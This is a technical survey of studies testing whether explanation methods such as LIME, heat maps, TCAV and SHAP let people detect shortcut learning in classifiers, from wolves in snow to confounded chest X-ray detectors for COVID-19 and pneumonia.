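Suppose a picture has two patches, an animal and some snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.15 with only the animal and 0.10 with neither. The linear model 0.10 + 0.75 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four values exactly, so the explanation is that the snow counts fifteen times as much as the animal.

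LIME can only attribute a prediction to the presence or absence of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no choice of patches can explain the prediction.

The experiment used 20 training photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

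The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

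| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. Twelve students had already thought of the snow from the pictures alone. No group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Every student judged a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have led them to distrust a good one.

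Ribeiro and colleagues compared a better and a worse model in a text experiment. They trained a classifier to tell forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it relied on words in the message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They trained a second classifier on the same data with many of these words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side mostly picked the second.

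Other workers saw only the worse classifier's explanations and marked words to delete. They didn't know about the web pages, and nobody told them which words were misleading. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. But the explanations were lists of words, and people need no special knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. With a heat map, people have to work out what the highlighted area contains.

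### Predicting the model's next answer

Asking people whether they trust a model does not show whether they understand it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) returned to the wolves and huskies with a stricter test. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, then predicted its output for new pictures without heat maps. Somebody who had worked out the rule about snow would do well.

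The usefulness of an explanation method is the accuracy of participants who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained without explanations. A score of 1 means the method made no difference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that half of the test pictures were ones the classifier got wrong. Otherwise a participant could have scored well just by naming the animal.

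Each method had about 30 crowd workers. Without explanations, workers predicted 62% of the answers correctly, averaged over three sessions. With Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the last layers of a network, they predicted 82%, for a score of 1.34. The other methods scored between 1.06 and 1.22.

Another group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the classifier. This group scored 0.95, so directing attention to conspicuous areas did not help. In the wolf task, at least, the real heat maps were more useful than maps of conspicuous areas, despite the doubts raised by Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment.

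The benefit was smaller on harder tasks. When the classifier sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, the methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13. On a set of ImageNet pictures, half of them misclassified, no method scored above 1.00, and Grad-CAM scored lowest, at 0.90. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this line of work, concludes that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. One reason Fel considers is that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model perceives there.

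The snow was a very simple shortcut. It filled a large part of the picture, there were only two classes, and the classifier's rule applied to every picture the participants saw.

### Four planted faults and a dog-breed model

Explanations might also reveal faults other than shortcuts. In the 2020 experiments that placed birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault. They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

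| Planted fault | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | All 15 methods gave weight to the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training pictures | Maps for a picture looked alike whether the model had learned the right or the wrong label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Trained weights reset, starting from the top layer | Maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several related methods hardly changed |
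| Pictures of a kind the model had never seen | Maps often looked like those from a suitable model, though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

The backgrounds gave the methods a strong signal to detect, since the network correctly classified 97% of pictures that contained only sky or bamboo. Even so, the methods' scores varied widely when compared with an ideal map that put all its weight on the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, which square the gradients or take their variance, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser standard, which allowed for how each method spreads weight over a background with no animal in front of it.

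A separate study tested whether people could use such maps. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some machine learning experience. They played the part of quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model had learned ten breeds, each against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Chihuahuas under a blue sky.

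Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels, the model with a reset top layer, and the model that was shown unfamiliar breeds. They said this was mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heat maps. They could not use wrong breeds to spot the model with the misleading backgrounds, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. For this model, most participants said that the heat map failed to highlight the part they expected.

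Their ratings depended on the attribution method. With plain gradients, the average was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the one with the shortcut. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, the averages were 3.77 and 1.98. But with integrated gradients, participants rated the sound model no higher than the one with the shortcut (2.81 against 3.05).

Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predicted labels because they can recognise dogs. Somebody who cannot read an X-ray could not check a model's labels in this way. The study also had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed.

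### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In these experiments the shortcut was visible in every picture. But a developer who does not know about a hospital tag may happen to inspect only X-rays without one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a larger test around this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and hand X-rays, which the models sorted into five stages of bone development.

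They planted three signals, each tied to a single class: a small text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a slight blur of the background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared on the pictures of children before puberty. Then they checked that the models had learned the shortcut, using a *spurious score*. For a signal c tied to class j, it is

SC = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

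Suppose a model puts 200 untagged X-rays into classes other than the one for children before puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into that class. Its spurious score is 180/200 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class, and they left out the models in between. The spurious models in the test therefore depend on a signal almost completely, which should make them the easiest to catch.

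For heat maps, they used SSIM to make four comparisons:

- The *known-signal measure* compares the spurious model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the two models' maps of a picture without the signal. If it is high, a developer who has only such pictures has nothing to notice.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps of a picture with the signal. If it is high, the normal model looks as guilty as the spurious one.
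- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. High is again bad.

As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high.

| Pictures and signal | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
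| Hands, tag | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands, tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands, tag | False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, tag | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag | False alarm, ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | Known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Hands, blur | Cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
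| Hands, blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

If a developer knows about the tag and inspects a tagged picture, all four methods mark the tag, but they mark it nearly as strongly when the model does not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's was (0.71).

Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, scored highest for known signals. But on hand X-rays without a tag, its maps for the two models had a similarity of 0.75, so people using this method are also the least likely to notice an unknown tag. This fits the 2020 result that its maps hardly depend on the network's upper layers.

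The results for the other three methods are harder to interpret. Their cause-for-concern scores for the tag are between 0.35 and 0.39, which means that the maps of untagged pictures did differ between the models. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag. They may be right, because a developer would have to recognise the difference as a fault, and two sound models could also produce different maps. But the published scores include no comparison between two sound models, so they are not enough to confirm the conclusion.

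The known-signal scores for the blur were so low that the maps failed even when the developer knew what to look for. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because a second table in the paper's appendix, which seems to report the same measure, gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays.

The researchers also tested TCAV, the concept-based method, and influence functions, which rank the training examples. For the hand images, the TCAV concepts included the joints and bones that a radiologist inspects. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV distinguished the spurious model from the normal one, but it failed on the blur. With only the ordinary concepts, the two models' scores were too similar to tell apart. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps did.

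Influence functions ranked more tagged training pictures near the top when the model relied on the tag, but only if the test picture also had a tag. A common check on such a ranking is the share of top examples that belong to the same class as the test picture. This check could be falsely reassuring, because the tagged pictures were all in one class and the share therefore rose when the model relied on a shortcut.

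### Participants with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, again on models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned a random group of participants, but not the others, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for deployment. The table gives the median ratings.

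| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that was warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. The group that was warned and saw SmoothGrad maps rated it at the middle of the scale.

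The explanations had some effect even on people who received no warning. Their median rating for the faulty model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any, a statistically significant difference. People shown influential examples also gave the sound model a median of 3, so their lower rating is little evidence that they noticed the fault. But people shown SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one. Their doubts weren't strong enough for them to reject the model, but similar doubts might lead a developer to investigate further.

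TCAV probably succeeded because an investigator had already suspected the tag, since TCAV tests only the concepts it is given. It produces a score labelled "tag", so a participant who has heard that a tag might be a problem only has to read the label, much as the crowd workers only had to read the word "Posting". With a SmoothGrad map, a participant has to find the tag among the other highlighted areas and decide whether the model depends on it. The false-alarm scores suggest that the map is often not enough to decide this. With influential examples, someone has to choose a tagged test picture and then notice that the top-ranked training pictures have tags too. Adebayo and colleagues describe these requirements but did not test which of them caused the difference in results.

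TCAV therefore works well for confirming a suspected shortcut but poorly for finding an unknown one. The researchers also tried ACE, a tool that cuts pictures into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so nobody has to name them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and the segmentation did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### A classifier that reads explanations

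Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than this suggests. They objected first to the measures. An SSIM score for heat maps and a statistical test for concepts have different units, so nobody can use them to compare methods. The SSIM scores can also mislead. Cardozo and colleagues found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure in one simple task, where 1 is perfect. (Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random images score close to zero, so the baseline seems to depend heavily on the pictures and how one prepares them.)

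Their alternative replaces the human judge with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and has to answer whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. With a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. D is 0 if the explanations have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to perfection for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead. A score of 50% means that the classifier learned nothing useful from the explanations.

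They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or whole-image noise as the shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30 of each. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Shapes and planted signal | Heat maps (integrated gradients) | Influential examples | Concepts |
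|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Solid shapes, square | 100.0 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| Solid shapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| Solid shapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

On the solid shapes, the classifier identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time even when the heat maps came from pictures that did not contain the signal or belong to the class it was tied to. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a fault in these maps, and they conclude that explanations often contain information about a shortcut that people cannot perceive.

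This result answers part of the objection by showing that a shortcut can change a model's explanations even on ordinary pictures, which the cause-for-concern scores had left open. It does not show that anyone can discover an unknown shortcut this way. The second classifier had learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the models in the test. A developer who could assemble such a training set would already know the shortcut. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would match the real problem more closely, but each classifier in these experiments was trained and tested on only one kind of signal.

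The claim about human perception was also not tested directly, because the study had no human participants. The 200-person study makes it plausible, but the two studies used different models, pictures and methods. The computer-drawn shapes are also much more uniform than X-rays or photographs, which may make small changes in a heat map easier for a classifier to detect.

### Charts that name the suspect feature

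The shortcut is easier to find when the model works on a table of named features, because an explanation can then list "sex" or "age" directly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied whether people notice bias in such a model and how much this depends on the design of the chart showing the explanation. The 818 participants, most of them not experts, saw seven decisions by a model that recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The examples included a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received different recommendations.

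Each participant saw charts in a single style. The researchers scored how well people understood the decisions, how much bias they perceived and how far they trusted the model. Scores differed clearly among six existing styles. Average comprehension was highest with LIME's bar charts (41.2) and lowest with Anchors, which states if-then rules (23.0). Perceived bias was highest with a SHAP force plot (15.0), which lines up the contributions of all features in one bar. It was lowest with ceteris-paribus profiles (10.5), which plot how the output would change if one feature changed and leave the reader to infer that feature's importance. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed this mainly to those people noticing more bias.

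Three controlled experiments tested for causal effects. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Biased model replaced by a fairer one, same chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
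| Same biased model, chart redesigned to make bias less apparent | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last two rows, redesigning the chart reduced perceived bias almost as much as replacing the model did, although the redesigned chart described the same unfair decisions. A company that wanted its model to look fair could get much of the effect by changing only the chart.

These people had an advantage over the participants in the image studies, since the word "sex" appeared in every chart. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to suspect discrimination. Some participants judged even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, so the perceived-bias score can rise even if nobody has detected how the model treats women. Self-interest also mattered. Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or who agreed that it should refuse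 them one, perceived much less bias than the others (d = −0.98), a larger difference than any the charts produced.

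## COVID-19 and pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays

In the studies of wolves, dog breeds and hand X-rays, the researchers planted the shortcut, so they could check whether an explanation revealed it. Networks that read chest X-rays have learned shortcuts that nobody planted. Their developers often pool images from several hospitals, and the hospital can then become a confounder, as in the example of the stamped X-rays.

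### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They used X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, only for testing. The labels came from radiologists' reports and marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the Mount Sinai labels also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

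The table gives the AUC of each network on new X-rays.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Most of the difference comes from telling the hospitals apart. Consider a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If t is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and u is the share of all other images that do, then

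AUC = (1 + t − u) / 2

In the pooled data, t is 91.5% and u is 20.1%, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images, which is higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

A network can follow such a rule only if it can recognise the hospital. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The researchers then looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

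Heat maps of the hospital-recognising network highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would have left plenty of information about the hospital. Because the maps come from a network trained to identify the hospital, they don't show whether the pneumonia networks used this information, only that it was available.

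To vary the training data, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but changed how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from the same mix | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
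| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The design and training procedure stayed the same, so the difference in disease rates must have caused the inflated internal scores. The evidence that this difference also harmed performance in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819). Of the three networks in the earlier comparison, the one trained on both hospitals performed best in Indiana, so pooling the data had made its test score misleading without making it a worse detector.

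### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and combined them with older collections of X-rays from other patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from an online collection of 408 X-rays, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays.

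Any systematic difference between the two sources thus predicted the diagnosis perfectly, which DeGrave and colleagues call worst-case confounding. It also rules out the popular remedy of training a network so that its inner activations carry no information about the source, because that would remove the information about the disease as well.

A second dataset seemed less likely to contain spurious correlations because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team had published both the 1,596 positive and the 96,270 negative X-rays. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were taken in different years.

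Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. This presumably means half of their performance above chance, since a two-class detector with 50% accuracy would do no better than guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from their own sources and poorly on the other dataset, which the researchers had not expected.

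External validation revealed this drop in performance without any explanation method, but performance can drop at another hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. X-rays in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while changing the data had a very sizable one.

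### Finding the cues

To identify what the networks relied on, the researchers first made heat maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. Instead of one neutral baseline, it averages over many real ones:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here x′ is a randomly drawn COVID-negative training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The map therefore explains how this patient's score differs from the scores of typical negative patients.

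Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted arrows that appeared only in images from publications, or the letters marking the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between sources. Others highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive image, the map highlighted the two bottom corners most strongly.

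A highlighted border does not show which of the border's features matter, so the researchers generated counterfactual images with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two sets of images. Network G turns negative X-rays into images that look positive, and F does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish the generated images from real ones, and G and F train until the generated images are hard to detect. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x keeps the translated image close to the patient's original X-ray.

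The translated images had denser or clearer lungs, and lung density is a real sign of the disease. They also gained or lost text markers, and their borders became lighter or darker. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the change at the borders to differences in patients' positions and in whether the beam passed through them from front to back or back to front.

The CycleGAN learns from the two sets of images, not from the detector, so its changes alone show only how the data differ. When the researchers gave the translated images to their detectors, the detectors reliably switched to the opposite diagnosis. Together, the changed features were therefore enough to determine the output, but this test does not show how much of the effect came from the markers and how much from the lungs.

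Researchers also edited X-rays by hand to test which features changed a detector's predictions. When they swapped the text markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million. For the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's score by more, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

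External validation could not have produced the finding about position, because positive and negative images differed in position in the same way in both datasets. A detector that used position would keep some of its score at the second site for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at both sites. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex everywhere, using sex as a cue could also raise the external score.

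They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. They directly measured a loss of half the performance, but the rest of the conclusion is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from position, sex or beam direction.

Heat maps can also miss a cue that isn't confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, differ in sharpness and contrast. These differences affect the whole image, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain.

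It is unclear whether these faults affected patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, several hospitals had deployed a detector called COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent. Janizek warned that such a system may seem to work well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many.

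### Planted marks and six kinds of explanation

The COVID-19 detectors had learned several cues at once, so they are a poor test of which explanation method works best. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, after adding one kind of mark at a time. The mark was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom of the image. They added it to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and to none of the negative ones. The test images had the same mark in the same proportion, so the networks' AUC rose with that proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

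Four of the five methods are gradient-based or appeared in earlier tests: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and a counterfactual generator called Gifsplanation. The fifth, SHAP, hides patches of the image in many combinations and assigns each patch its average effect on the model's output. Suppose the output is 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.8 with only the tag visible, 0.4 with only the heart visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the tag adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the heart, so the tag gets the average, 0.6. The heart gets 0.2 by the same calculation.

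They also tested Attri-Net, a model designed to be interpretable. It generates a map for each disease and then predicts the disease from that map with logistic regression, so the map is part of the computation.

Two scores measured success. *Confounder sensitivity* is the share of the mark's pixels that are in the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.75. The other score is the correlation between the attribution maps of the same X-ray with and without the mark, which should be low if the mark changes the prediction.

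Attri-Net had the best balance of the two scores. SHAP was the best of the other methods and did extremely well on the tag, which is small enough to fit inside the patches SHAP uses. It did poorly on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net marked in a readable way in the examples shown. The gradient methods did poorly, in line with Adebayo and colleagues' results on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation gave the mark about the same weight whether or not the training data had contained it.

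The conclusion about guided backpropagation is less certain than it appears, because both scores use only X-rays in which adding the mark reverses the prediction. For a network trained without marks, these are the few images in which the mark still affects the output. A faithful map should highlight the mark in those images, yet Sun and colleagues treat a sensitivity of zero as ideal.

The advice to prefer SHAP for an existing network is reasonable for small, compact marks. But the study had no human participants, so it does not show that developers would notice a tag they didn't already know about on a SHAP map.

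### Predictions from X-rays without lungs

An investigator who does not know the shortcut may still know where the disease should be visible. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid that part of the image and measured what a network could still predict. They studied five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs), using 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative images. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images with only the lungs. Each kind of mask followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

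Networks that were never given the area inside the rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam scored 0.72 and 0.60. The networks must therefore have used other information, or extracted more from these three facts than the simple model could.

The networks trained on full images did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. With only the lungs visible, the networks scored near or below chance for effusion and pneumonia. This comparison is harder to interpret, because these networks had never seen lungs on a black background. Masking to the exact lung outline also removes the heart and the space where effusion collects.

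A radiology resident with five years of experience read a sample of 75 images to check whether the remaining parts of the image held legitimate clues. Of 35 cases in images with the lungs hidden, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident did much worse than the networks, but this does not establish that the images held no clues, because there was only one reader, who often lacked needed context such as the direction of the beam.

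SHAP maps showed some of what the networks used. One map for an enlarged heart marked the patient's pacemaker as well as the heart. A pacemaker is a sign of treatment, like a chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) describes a similar case in which a network correctly predicted a fracture, but its map marked the neck brace and not the broken collarbone. Other SHAP maps marked image edges, and Sourget and colleagues could see no reason why the networks gave weight to them.

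Information outside the lungs did not transfer well. On X-rays from the NIH collection, networks trained on images without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, and those trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. Training on the lungs alone did not fix this, since those networks scored between 0.51 and 0.67.

Masking gave the opposite impression when the task was to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors judge glaucoma partly by the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the paler cup inside it. A network given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while one given everything except the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when the mask was a rectangle. The heat maps also marked the disc, so both checks suggested that the network used the right evidence.

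The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones unchanged. The AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. Doctors look at the size of the cup relative to the disc, and a large disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The network was using the right region but apparently measuring disc size instead of this ratio. Because disc size varies between populations, the network could be less accurate for people who are under-represented in the training data. A heat map cannot reveal this problem because the cup and disc are in the same place.

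The test is also limited because the hole in the black mask was the same size as the disc, which gave the disc-only network an unusually easy cue. A network trained on full photographs sees no such hole, so it is unclear whether it relies on disc size as strongly.

### Adding one disease to a healthy X-ray

Hiding the lungs can show whether a network relies on cues outside them, but a network can also confuse one disease with another. Many X-ray models predict a dozen conditions at once, and seriously ill patients tend to have several. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung et al., 2026) tested for this confusion by adding a single disease to a real X-ray and recording which other predictions changed.

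RoentMod is an image generator that edits an X-ray according to a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Six of the eight diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped them.

They then edited X-rays with no recorded disease and gave both the original and edited versions to four existing models. Because the models' outputs had different scales, they converted each output to a percentile of that model's predictions for the whole patient collection. If an original X-ray ranks at the 30th percentile for pneumonia and adding a lung mass moves it to the 80th, the shift is 50 percentile points.

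All four models raised their predictions for diseases that nobody had added. ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model, was among the worst, with median shifts of 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and for oedema (fluid in the lungs). Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still moved its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these shifts may be correct, because the generated images often showed findings that the text had not specified. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images for oedema and in 35% to 50% of those for most of the other diseases. RoentMod's generator had learned from hospital data in which these conditions occur together. Such added findings contaminate a stress test, but an earlier tool, DiffChest, makes use of them. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*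 (2023) describes how DiffChest generates X-rays of a disease and looks for other features that appear with it, such as a catheter alongside pneumonia.

Even if an edit meant only to add oedema also enlarged the heart, that would not easily explain why the prediction for hernia changed. In at least one model, heat maps supported the shortcut explanation, showing that the model gave weight to the added disease and not to the area where the predicted disease would be. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for a person to see.

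They also used the edited images to try to fix the problem. They trained a new network on 136,000 synthetic images and X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients, and compared it with an existing network of the same design trained only on NIH images. The table gives both networks' AUC on new NIH images and on PadChest, which neither network had trained on.

| Disease | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
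|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
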